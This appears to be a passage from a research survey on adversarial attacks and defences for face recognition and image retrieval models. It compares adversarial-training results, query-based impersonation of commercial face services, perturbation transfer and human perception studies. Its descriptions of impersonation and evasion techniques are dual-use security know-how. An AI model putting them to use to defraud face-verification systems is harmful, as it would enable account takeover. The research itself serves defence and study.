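Aiming at one image is the simplest choice, but the result depends on which image the attacker has. Aiming at an average is more reliable if the system itself uses averages, or if the attacker wants many results from the target class, as with hashing. It is also the same as minimising the average squared distance to a whole set of references. With $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for their embeddings and $\beta$ for the average,

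$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|u-p_i\|^2=\|u-\beta\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|p_i-\beta\|^2 ,$$

and the last term doesn't depend on $u$. The majority vote is the version of this for bits.

Under the nearest-reference rule, however, aiming at the average of the target's references can produce the wrong label. In the earlier example, the target has references at $(-3,0)$ and $(5.5,0)$, and A is at $(0,0)$. The target's average is $(1.25,\,0)$, which is closer to A than to either of the target's own references, so an attack that matched it would get the label A. Aiming at the target's nearest reference avoids this, but the nearest reference isn't always the one that takes the smallest perturbation to reach. An objective for finding a small perturbation also has to include the rivals, as the ranking loss of Zhou and colleagues and the margins for metric models do.

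The table compares the main experiments by what they aimed at and what they measured.

| Study | Aim | Limit on the change | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | One image | 10 levels | Label and remaining distance |
| Rozsa and colleagues | Average of up to 50 images | None, but at most 500 steps | Success and visual similarity when the attack stopped |
| Zhong and Deng | One image | 5 or 10 levels | Success |
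| Bai and colleagues | Majority code of nine images | About 8 levels | Search results and average size |
| Zhou and colleagues | A place in the list | 8 or 77 levels | Place reached |
| Bouniot and colleagues | Away from the right person | 5 levels | Search results |
| Sawai and Zhou | A class description | 32 levels | Success at a given cosine |

Only Rozsa and colleagues let the size of the change vary with the difficulty of the target and measured it at the first success. Even their attack steers towards the average of the target region rather than its nearest edge, so it may overshoot the minimum. The other targeted experiments show what an attack can achieve within a set limit on the change. The tightest limit is 5 levels, used by Zhong and Deng, and the true minimum may be well below that.

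## Training experiments: whether defences make targeted attacks costlier

The main defence against small perturbations is to train the network on perturbed inputs. In face verification, this makes the perturbation needed for impersonation about ten times as large under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but lowers accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. For systems that return the nearest label, most experiments measure only how often an attack causes any error. This limits how easily an attacker can get a chosen label, but doesn't give the size of the perturbation needed.

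### Adversarial training with pairs and triplets

For an ordinary classifier with weights $\theta$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack on each training image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs a short attack on each batch and then updates the weights.

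A metric loss complicates the attack because it has no separate term for each image. Panum and colleagues train on batches of 112 images, two from each class, so each image can form a pair with 111 others. Perturbing one image changes the loss of all 111 pairs, and the worst perturbation for one pair may be harmless for another.

The most literal version of adversarial training would perturb the whole dataset at once, which is impractical. Panum and colleagues instead give each pair or triplet its own perturbation and apply it to only one member:

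$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(i,j)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\bigl(f(x_i),\,f(x_j+\delta)\bigr).$$

The same image can then have a different perturbation in each pair, which is at least as severe as a single perturbation shared by all of them. (They also propose a version that penalises the furthest any perturbation can move an embedding, which directly targets the sensitivity in the Lipschitz bound.)

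The training experiments perturb the positive, the example that shares the anchor's class. Perturbing the negative could bring it very close to the anchor, and such small distances can make training unstable. But this choice means that the model never sees a targeted attack during training. The positive appears in the triplet loss only through its distance to the anchor, so the perturbation pushes it away from its own class in whatever direction is easiest, not towards any particular other class.

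### Results for any wrong label

Panum and colleagues started from ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. To save computation, they trained against an attack with a random start and a single gradient step. They tested with five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input back within the perturbation budget after each step. The test attack pushed each image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class. The table gives Recall at 1 in per cent for contrastive loss, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels). VisualPhish contains screenshots of genuine and phishing websites.

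| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 59.1 | 58.2 | 3.9 | 20.3 |
| CARS196 (cars) | 74.0 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 |
| SOP (products) | 71.8 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| VisualPhish | 78.2 | 76.8 | 35.7 | 56.7 |

On the products, adversarial training raised recall under attack from 0.7% to 53.6% and lowered clean recall by 5.1 points. (The paper's text once gives the 53.6% as 56.3%, apparently with two digits swapped.) Under attack, the defended network kept about 80% of its clean recall on products but only 35% on birds. With triplet loss, recall under attack on the products rose less, from 0.2% to 39.3%. On the phishing data, the new network did better than VisualPhishNet, an earlier attempt at a robust metric model, which scored 42.8% under attack.

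Panum and colleagues define the targeted problem as finding the smallest perturbation, but all their tests are untargeted and limit the perturbation to a fixed size. Even their Carlini–Wagner test doesn't measure the smallest perturbation, because they clipped the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of 4 at every step and recorded only recall. The clipped attack was also weaker than PGD, leaving recall on the products at 63.2%, while PGD reduced it to 51.6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, though a longer attack might reduce it further.

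### What these results imply for a chosen label

If no attack within a given budget can make the network mislabel an image, no targeted attack within that budget can produce a chosen wrong label on it. Targeted attacks can therefore succeed on no more images than the strongest possible attack causes the network to mislabel. If the five-step attack were the strongest possible, an attacker with the same budget could produce a chosen wrong label on at most 46.4% of the product images, however they picked the targets. For the undefended network the limit would be 99.3%, which is almost no restriction.

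The success rate for a target picked at random could be far below 46.4%, because the test set has about 11,000 products and an image counts as a failure if the attacker can reach even one wrong product. Some failures involve no attack, because the defended network mislabels a third of the clean images.

The untargeted result also doesn't show that every target has become harder to reach. In the earlier two-dimensional example with one reference for C, the smallest perturbation had size 1 for B and 3 for C. Suppose a defence raises the untargeted minimum from 1 to 2. Both targets then require a perturbation of at least 2, but the minimum for C could have fallen from 3 to 2. An experiment that counts only errors at one budget can't detect that C has become easier to reach.

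Researchers test defences with untargeted attacks because a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted ones, as Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. They added a triplet loss to the adversarial training of an ordinary classifier, with the attacked image as the anchor. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.7% to 51.6% under a 20-step untargeted attack. Untargeted tests suit a defender who wants to prevent all errors, but a defender worried about impersonation also needs to know the smallest perturbation that produces each label.

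### Preventing collapse

Training on stronger attacks should make a network more robust, but with triplets it can destroy the embedding. Zhou and Patel explain this through a triplet's hardness,

$$H=\|f(a)-f(p)\|-\|f(a)-f(n)\| ,$$

where $a$ is the anchor, $p$ the positive and $n$ the negative. The triplet loss is $\max(0,\,H+m)$, with a margin $m$ of 0.2 in their experiments. If the network maps every image to the same point, all distances are zero, so $H=0$ and the loss is 0.2. That is a poor result for ordinary triplets. But if the attack can push most triplets above $H=0$, mapping everything to one point lowers the loss, and training may settle there.

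Anti-Collapse Triplet, an earlier defence by Zhou and colleagues, perturbs the positive and the negative until their embeddings coincide, then trains the network to separate them. When the embeddings coincide, the triplet's hardness $H$ is 0, and the attack can't raise $H$ any further.

In 2022, Zhou and Patel, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, introduced a more flexible method, Hardness Manipulation. It perturbs all three images to minimise

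$$\max(0,\ H_D-H)^2 ,$$

where $H_D$ is the hardness they want. While $H$ is below $H_D$, the attack takes the same steps as one that maximises the loss. Once $H$ reaches $H_D$, the gradient vanishes and the attack stops. In the version they recommend, $H_D=-\min(\ell,\,0.2)$, where $\ell$ is the loss at the previous training step. Early in training, when the loss is high, the attack stops at a hardness of $-0.2$, where the triplet just meets the margin. If the loss later falls to 0.05, the attack continues to $-0.05$, so the examples become harder as the network improves.

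Setting $H_D$ to zero throughout made the network collapse. On the bird photographs, Recall at 1 fell to 0.8%, and attacks couldn't move the embeddings because every image had the same one. Yet this useless network scored 29.7 on Zhou and Patel's overall robustness scale, which combines ten measurements. An undefended network scored 3.8, and the recommended version scored 32.4. In terms of the Lipschitz bound, both the collapsed network's sensitivity and the distances between labels had fallen to zero.

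Two of the ten measurements concern a chosen target. In one, the attacker perturbs the query to raise a chosen image in the results. In the other, the attacker brings one image's embedding as close as possible to another's. The table shows the results for birds with a budget of 8 grey levels, and gives ranks as percentages, where 0 is the top of the list.

| Training | Clean Recall at 1 (%) | Place of the chosen image | Cosine with the target image | Overall score |
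|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
| Anti-Collapse Triplet | 30.6 | 12.6 | 0.547 | 31.3 |
| Hardness Manipulation | 38.0 | 11.6 | 0.567 | 32.4 |
| Hardness Manipulation with intra-class term | 37.2 | 14.7 | 0.806 | 33.5 |

Without a defence, targeted attacks on image retrieval moved the chosen image to within about the first three of some 5,900 photographs on average. With the Hardness Manipulation defence, the image reached only about 680th place on average, and it would need first place to determine the label. With the same defence, the average place was 18% of the way down the list for cars and 32% for products. These averages aren't success rates, because the attacks may still have put some images first.

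The last row shows why cosine is a poor measure of how easily an attacker gets a label. The intra-class term penalises the network when an attacked image moves further from its original embedding than the positive is. With this term, the chosen image ended up lower in the list even though the final cosine with the target rose from 0.567 to 0.806. Zhou and Patel observed that the term gives even unperturbed images of different things similar embeddings, so the attack brings the query closer to its target, but many other images are close to the query as well.

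Anti-Collapse Triplet has the lower cosine on all three datasets, although Hardness Manipulation has the better overall score. A score that combines targeted and untargeted attacks can therefore obscure which defence makes a particular target harder to reach.

Clean recall fell by 16 points on birds and 14 points on products, but rose from 62.5% to 63.2% on cars. Zhou and Patel attribute much of their method's clean recall to how they select triplets. The undefended network used random triplets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

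### Ensembles and newer retrieval models

Ke trains several networks together for systems that cluster unlabelled images. Such systems are harder to defend because the attacker can perturb both images in a comparison. The attacker also has no label to choose in advance, so the closest equivalent of a targeted attack would be to move an image into the same cluster as another particular image.

Ke divides the training data into as many parts as there are networks and leaves a different part out of each network's training. Ke perturbs images using the summed gradients of all the networks, then trains each network on the perturbed images. At test time, each network predicts a label and the ensemble outputs the most common one. The table gives Recall at 1, in per cent, under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8 levels. Clean recall is in brackets.

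| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one network | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 7.2 (53.3) | 18.0 (53.2) | 24.0 (52.8) |
| CARS196 (cars) | 5.5 (51.4) | 14.2 (40.0) | 22.8 (54.7) |
| In-Shop (clothing) | 16.3 (61.0) | 38.1 (57.3) | 43.2 (58.7) |

Part of the benefit may come from voting alone. Three networks that Ke trained individually scored 17.9% on birds when they voted, about the same as one adversarially trained network. Ke chose voting partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but an attacker can instead follow the networks' summed gradients, as Ke does in training. Some of the measured robustness might therefore disappear under an attack designed for the ensemble.

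Voting affects the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label $t$. With three networks, the attacker must make at least two of them output $t$, unless all three disagree and a tie-break favours $t$. The smallest perturbation that makes two networks output $t$ is at least as large as the second smallest of the three individual minima. Ke tests only untargeted attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

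Later work reduces the loss of clean accuracy by starting from a strong network and keeping it close to its original state. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, study systems that work out where a camera is by finding the most similar photograph with a known location. Their attack maximises

$$\min_{p\in P}\|f(x')-p\|-\min_{n\in N}\|f(x')-n\| ,$$

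where $P$ contains the embeddings of photographs from the right place and $N$ those of the five nearest photographs from other places. This is the nearest-reference margin with the roles reversed, so the attack succeeds when any wrong place comes first. With a budget of just one grey level, the two undefended models they tested kept at most 0.2% Recall at 1.

Their defence trains the network to rank even the most distant photograph of the right place ahead of the wrong ones. It also penalises the squared distance between the attacked image's embedding and the original network's embedding of the clean image. A collapsed network would have a high loss on this second term. As a further precaution, they stop training if the network's nearest neighbours overlap too little with the original network's.

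The experiments allowed a loss of at most five points of clean recall on validation data. Within that limit, recall under attack rose from zero to 47.3% for one model and 55.3% for the other, while adversarial training without the anchor term produced no usable network. On the test sets, the anchored networks matched the most robust unanchored ones at 2 levels and had about ten more points of clean recall. At 4 levels, they were 6 to 9 points less robust. They also lost up to 24 points of clean recall on test sets that differ strongly from the training data, so the five-point limit didn't hold in every setting.

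Adversarial training may reduce clean recall less when the correct match is another version of the same picture. *ARIA* (2022), a system for tracing images to their source, was trained with a perturbation budget of 4 levels. With 2 million distractor images in the database, it reached 91.6% recall on clean queries and 85.1% under attack, compared with 80.1% and 0.0% for the main earlier system.

### Measurements on faces

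Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence against their own attack, Face-Off. They trained a face model on 23,435 photographs of 50 people from the VGGFace2 collection, with perturbed photographs making up half of the training mix. They generated the perturbations using the Carlini–Wagner attack with their hinge loss, then multiplied each one by three.

Defending the model lowered the share of clean photographs it matched to the right person from 60.13% to 48.22%, a drop of 11.9 points. For attacked photographs, the share rose from 41.49% to 48.59%, a gain of 7.1 points.

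The gain is weak evidence of robustness, because the defended model did slightly better on attacked photographs than on clean ones. The test attack left the undefended model right 41% of the time, whereas white-box attacks on other undefended models reduced recall almost to zero. The accuracy figures also don't show how often the model returned the label the attacker wanted.

The strongest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who used bisection with a 20-step attack to estimate the minimum perturbation for impersonation on ordinary and adversarially trained face models. They used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 grey levels for adversarial training. The table matches models by training loss and gives the median minimum perturbation, in grey levels, before and after adversarial training. Accuracy is on clean pairs from LFW.

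| Training loss | Impersonation | Dodging | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 1.25 → 12.69 | 1.50 → 9.88 | 99.6 → 88.9 |
| AM-Softmax | 0.92 → 10.64 | 1.41 → 9.88 | 99.2 → 85.0 |
| CosFace | 1.09 → 10.02 | 1.78 → 9.83 | 99.7 → 86.2 |
| ArcFace | 1.25 → 11.42 | 1.72 → 9.89 | 99.7 → 87.7 |

After training, the median perturbation needed for impersonation was 9 to 12 times as large, and the median for dodging was 5.5 to 7 times as large. Before training, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging in all four cases, as it did in 14 of the 15 ordinary models that Yang and colleagues tested. After training, it needed a larger one in all four. The models' different thresholds may explain part of this reversal.

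The increase is much smaller under the $\ell_2$ norm, which the training didn't use. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the median for impersonation rose by a factor of 3 to 5, somewhat more than the doubling that Sitawarin and Wagner found between a plain digit classifier and an adversarially trained one.

All these medians are upper bounds, and they depend on the attack more for some models than for others. For the defended SphereFace model, a single-step attack gave a median of 19.56 levels and the 20-step attack gave 12.69, so a longer search might reduce it further. Of the six defended models, SphereFace had the highest $\ell_\infty$ median for impersonation but the lowest $\ell_2$ median. The results also cover only verification against one photograph, so they don't measure how adversarial training changes the perturbation needed to rank first in a gallery.

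Yang and colleagues also tested defences that alter the photograph before it reaches an ordinary network. JPEG compression had little effect against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The median $\ell_2$ perturbation for impersonation was 0.67 levels per pixel value (root mean square). Random resizing and padding raised the median to 2.02, within the range of 1.93 to 2.51 for the adversarially trained models, and kept clean accuracy at 99.4%. But the randomness makes the gradient noisy, so an attack that averages it over many random versions of the photograph might find a smaller perturbation.

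## Face recognition services and human viewers

A commercial face recognition service keeps its network secret, and often its reference photographs too. An outsider therefore can't compute the network's gradients and has only two ways to estimate the smallest perturbation. One is to compute it on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the service, but a perturbation only just large enough for the substitute usually fails on other networks. The other is to submit altered photographs to the service and use its answers to guide the search, which can take thousands of submissions per photograph.

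Both fraud and privacy motivate this work. A fraudster who wants to get into someone's account needs a targeted attack, called impersonation. Someone who wants to post photographs without being recognised needs only an untargeted attack, called dodging, or obfuscation in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026). In practice, many privacy tools also use targeted attacks, hiding a person by making the photograph match somebody else.

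### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker learns only the system's decision, such as whether two photographs match. Their search starts from a photograph of the target and repeatedly tries random changes. It keeps a change if the system still accepts the image as the target and the image is closer to the photograph the attacker wants to alter.

Purely random changes almost never bring the image closer to the original. The photographs have 37,632 pixel values, and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the original, so a step along it increases the distance. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of an improvement shrinks with the square of the number of pixel values. They therefore bias every step towards the original and favour the pixels whose changes have helped before.

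The table gives perturbation sizes after 100,000 queries on three open face models, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value in grey levels. For identification, the target was a random person from a gallery of 500.

| Model | Verification, dodging | Verification, impersonation | Identification, any wrong name | Identification, chosen name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
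| CosFace | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| ArcFace | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.30 |

In the identification test, both attacks started from the same 500 photographs, so the last two columns are comparable. Getting a chosen name took a perturbation 27% to 52% larger than getting any wrong name, a smaller difference than in most of the classifier experiments. In verification, impersonation took the smaller perturbation on all three models, as it had with full access to CosFace.

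These sizes are only upper bounds on the minimum. For CosFace in verification, they are about 20% smaller than the perturbations that Dong and colleagues found with full access to the network. A long search that uses only the network's answers can therefore do at least as well as an attack that follows gradients, so hiding the network gives little protection against someone who can submit unlimited photographs.

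The estimate is much worse with fewer queries. For a chosen name on ArcFace, the perturbation measured 15.5 levels after 1,000 queries, 2.4 after 10,000 and 1.3 after 100,000. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) points out that large numbers of queries also cost money, take time and may make the operator suspicious.

Dong and colleagues also tried impersonation on a public verification service run by Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs and at most 10,000 queries for each. They counted a similarity score above 90 out of 100 as a match. The average perturbation was 12.9 levels, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 on the open models after the same number of queries. Two older search methods needed about 33 levels. The service may be harder to fool, or the threshold of 90 may be stricter than the open models' thresholds, but ten pairs are too few to tell.

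Strict thresholds don't rule out impersonation. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) reported a 92.8% success rate on LFW at a commercial service's confidence threshold of 99 out of 100 in *Breaking High Confidence*. However, their method reconstructs a whole face instead of looking for a small perturbation.

### Why larger perturbations transfer better

The smallest perturbation for a substitute network puts the photograph on the edge of the target region, where the target and another identity are equally close. Even a slight difference between the substitute and the service's network can put the photograph outside that region.

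To make this precise, let $L$ be the target's lead, which is the distance from the photograph's embedding to the nearest rival minus the distance to the target. Suppose that the hidden network's distances differ from the substitute's by at most $\eta$. The rival may then be closer by $\eta$ and the target further away by $\eta$, so

$$L_{\text{hidden}}\ \ge\ L_{\text{substitute}}-2\eta .$$

The perturbation is certain to transfer if the lead on the substitute is more than $2\eta$. The smallest perturbation has a lead of zero, so it is certain to transfer only if the networks agree exactly.

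In the two-dimensional example, the smallest perturbation that gives the input $(1,0)$ the label C has size 1.79 and ends at $(1.8,\,1.6)$. A hidden system that places C's nearer reference at $(2,\,4.4)$ instead of $(2,4)$ would label $(1.8,\,1.6)$ as A. Making the perturbation 12% longer, for a size of 2.00, produces the label C and almost exactly matches the hidden system's own minimum. In general, the direction will also be wrong, so the enlarged perturbation can be far larger than the hidden system's minimum.

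In Face-Off, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compute a perturbation on a substitute network, using the loss discussed earlier, and multiply it by a constant, which they call amplification. Their argument for amplification bounds the difference between the two networks' embeddings of the same photograph. That difference is undefined for the pair of networks they use to check the argument, because one produces 128 numbers and the other 512. Bounding distances instead avoids the problem. They also count a transfer as successful if the embedding moves farther from the person's own average embedding, but the label changes only if somebody else's average is now closer.

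The tests of transfer between open models used photographs of ten celebrities, giving 90 pairs of source and target. A targeted attack counted as a success if the altered photograph was closer to the target than to any of the other nine people. Both targeted and untargeted attacks succeeded more often as amplification increased. Amplification had more effect than the confidence margin $\kappa$, and the choice of norm or attack algorithm made little difference.

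Newer attacks still lose most of their effectiveness on models the attacker cannot access. With full access, Zhong and Deng could impersonate practically anyone using perturbations of at most 5 grey levels. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* allows 10 levels, but one of its standard attacks, computed on a small face network, achieved an average impersonation success rate of only 25.6% on other networks.

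The same altered photographs failed to match their owner 99.2% of the time on the network used to make them, but only 2.2% and 18.2% of the time on two others. None of the seven standard attacks in the paper did better than 18.2% on a hidden model. A modified attack discards the smallest pixel changes and uses the freed pixels to push the embedding away from the owner. This raised the rates on the other two networks to 7.3% and 36.4% and left impersonation about the same, at 26.6%. A photograph that matches both its owner and the target may still be useful to a fraudster, but it doesn't protect the owner's privacy.

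### Face-Off's tests on commercial services

In August 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues submitted altered photographs to three commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. They used one pair of people, perturbing images of the actor Matt Damon towards Leonardo DiCaprio. But they recorded each service's confidence score for a match with Damon, and counted a score below one half as a success. The test therefore mainly measures the loss of the true match, and provides little evidence of how often a service would return DiCaprio's name. Their only example of that outcome comes from Google's image search.

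With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the score fell below one half at a perturbation $\ell_2$ norm of about 4.5 on one service, 6 on another and 12 on the third. The norm needed varied by a factor of almost three, even though the two people and the substitute network were the same.

Two years later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues submitted the same images again. The perturbations still worked on all three services, to varying degrees, so the researchers concluded that the companies had not introduced defences. That is plausible, but images of one person are weak evidence about a whole service.

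Another test, on 30 pairings of six people, checked whether the right person was still among a service's top three matches. When the perturbations were computed without a confidence margin and enlarged 1.8 times, the right person stayed in the top three in 96%, 78% and 95% of cases on the three services. When they were enlarged 6.6 times, the figures fell to 40%, 12% and 40%. Someone who relied on the smallest perturbation that worked on the substitute network would have had almost no protection.

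Chandrasekaran and colleagues also noticed that photographs of some people, including members of minorities, did not transfer to the services even with heavy amplification. They suspect bias in the training data but call their observations inconclusive.

### Where practice stands

Research has concentrated on attackers with full access to the model. Six of the eight attacks that Kilany and Mahfouz compare in their 2026 survey assume full access, and only one treats the model as a black box throughout. Most of the eight date from before 2021, so the comparison is a better guide to the field's history than to current attacks.

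Recent privacy tools have largely stopped limiting the norm of the perturbation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Flux-Guard* that protective noise often leaves visible artefacts, and that researchers have moved on to digital make-up and edits made with image generators. Their tool edits a photograph as the user requests, for instance by altering a facial attribute, and disguises the person's identity at the same time.

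DiffAIM (Wang and colleagues, 2025) edits a photograph inside an image generator so that face recognition networks match it to a chosen person. Wang and colleagues computed the edits on three face networks and tested them on a fourth. In verification, the altered photographs matched the target 86% of the time on average, compared with 26% for an ordinary norm-limited attack and 5% for unaltered photographs. The match threshold was fairly loose and would accept one in 100 pairs of strangers.

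In identification, the target ranked first only 35% of the time, although it was in the top five 84% of the time. To rank first, it had to beat another photograph of the original person and about 500 others in the gallery. An impersonation rate from verification can therefore greatly overstate how often an attack produces the chosen name. Two commercial services gave DiffAIM's photographs average similarity scores of about 72 and 55 out of 100 for the target, but these are not success rates.

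Protection is also harder to sustain than fraud, because a fraudster needs to succeed only once, while a photograph posted for years has to withstand every model that anyone later runs on it. The photograph also can't be changed once somebody has copied it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that friends can undo the protection by tagging the person correctly.

A fraudster needs control over the image file that reaches the system, as when a bank lets people open an account with an uploaded photograph. Fooling a camera takes a physical object such as a mask, a printed picture or a screen. Kilany and Mahfouz treat this as a separate kind of attack and note that it is usually easier for human staff to notice.

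### Whether viewers notice a small perturbation

The smallest perturbation in a given norm isn't necessarily the least visible. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. They asked people to alter photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, increasing the change step by step until they could just notice it. The study used ten kinds of change, including two made by attack algorithms. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

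If people judged changes by some norm, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. The sizes differed widely: for the panda, the median $\ell_1$ size was about 1,070,000 for one attack and 8,900 for scattered dots. Sen and colleagues then changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, all by the same amount, so the size of the change in any $\ell_p$ norm didn't depend on where the values were. People noticed the changes at a median of 37 levels around the eyes but 62 when they were scattered, which rules out every $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_3$ norm, which attacks rarely use, was the least bad fit.

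Their results also give a rough scale for the attacks on faces. On the macaw, people noticed an adversarial change at a median of about 2 levels (root mean square) and a uniform change of the whole image at 8.5. The perturbations that Dong and colleagues found on open models, at 0.6 to 1.3 levels, are below both thresholds, while the 12.9 levels for the commercial service are above both. This comparison is loose because the face photographs are smaller and people may look at faces differently. Participants could also go back to the original at any time, but someone who receives only the altered photograph can't.

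Other studies reach the same conclusion about norms. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected people's ratings of adversarial images and reported that the usual norms don't correlate with human judgement. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of rotating or shifting an image slightly, which is almost invisible but changes many pixels by a lot.

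Distances between network features can predict what people notice better or worse than pixel norms do. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a similarity measure based on a network's internal activations, agrees well with what people notice across seven kinds of attack. But Sen and colleagues found that distance in the last hidden layer of the attacked network matched human perception very poorly. Just-noticeable changes to the macaw moved those features by a median of 1.8 when the changes were scattered red dots and 13.6 when they were adversarial. This is expected because an attack is designed to move the features a long way while altering the picture little. For the same reason, the distance a metric model uses to recognise people is a bad measure of how visible an attack on it is.

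Large changes can also go unnoticed if they look natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested two attacks that don't limit the norm of the perturbation, one that changes colours and one that changes textures. In the test, 598 people saw pairs of an original and an altered image for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

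Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of perturbed face images each and choose the one they favoured, with one image in each pair perturbed under $\ell_\infty$ and the other under $\ell_2$. Of the 1,000 judgements, 468 favoured $\ell_\infty$ and 532 favoured $\ell_2$, which they report as no clear preference ($p=0.15$). A standard test against an even split gives $p$ of about 0.04, but it assumes independent judgements, and these weren't independent because each person made 20. Any preference is small in either case, and a comparison between two perturbed images doesn't show whether people would have noticed either perturbation on its own.

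Their larger study, with 423 participants, measured how much perturbation people would accept. In the first part, 167 people rated a portrait and 163 rated a picture in which the face was only a small part, with perturbations enlarged 1.4 to 2.4 times. About 40% had no objection to posting at least one version of the portrait. Most were willing to post the other picture at all but the highest levels, and one participant wondered whether all the images were the same. In the second part, 93 people uploaded their own photographs. Nearly all of those concerned about privacy would have posted the result at any level, while the others became less willing as the perturbation grew.

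People will thus accept visible changes, at least for privacy, but the levels they rated may have been too low to protect it. In the top-three test, which used a different substitute network, the right person was still among the top matches at least 78% of the time when perturbations were enlarged 1.8 times.
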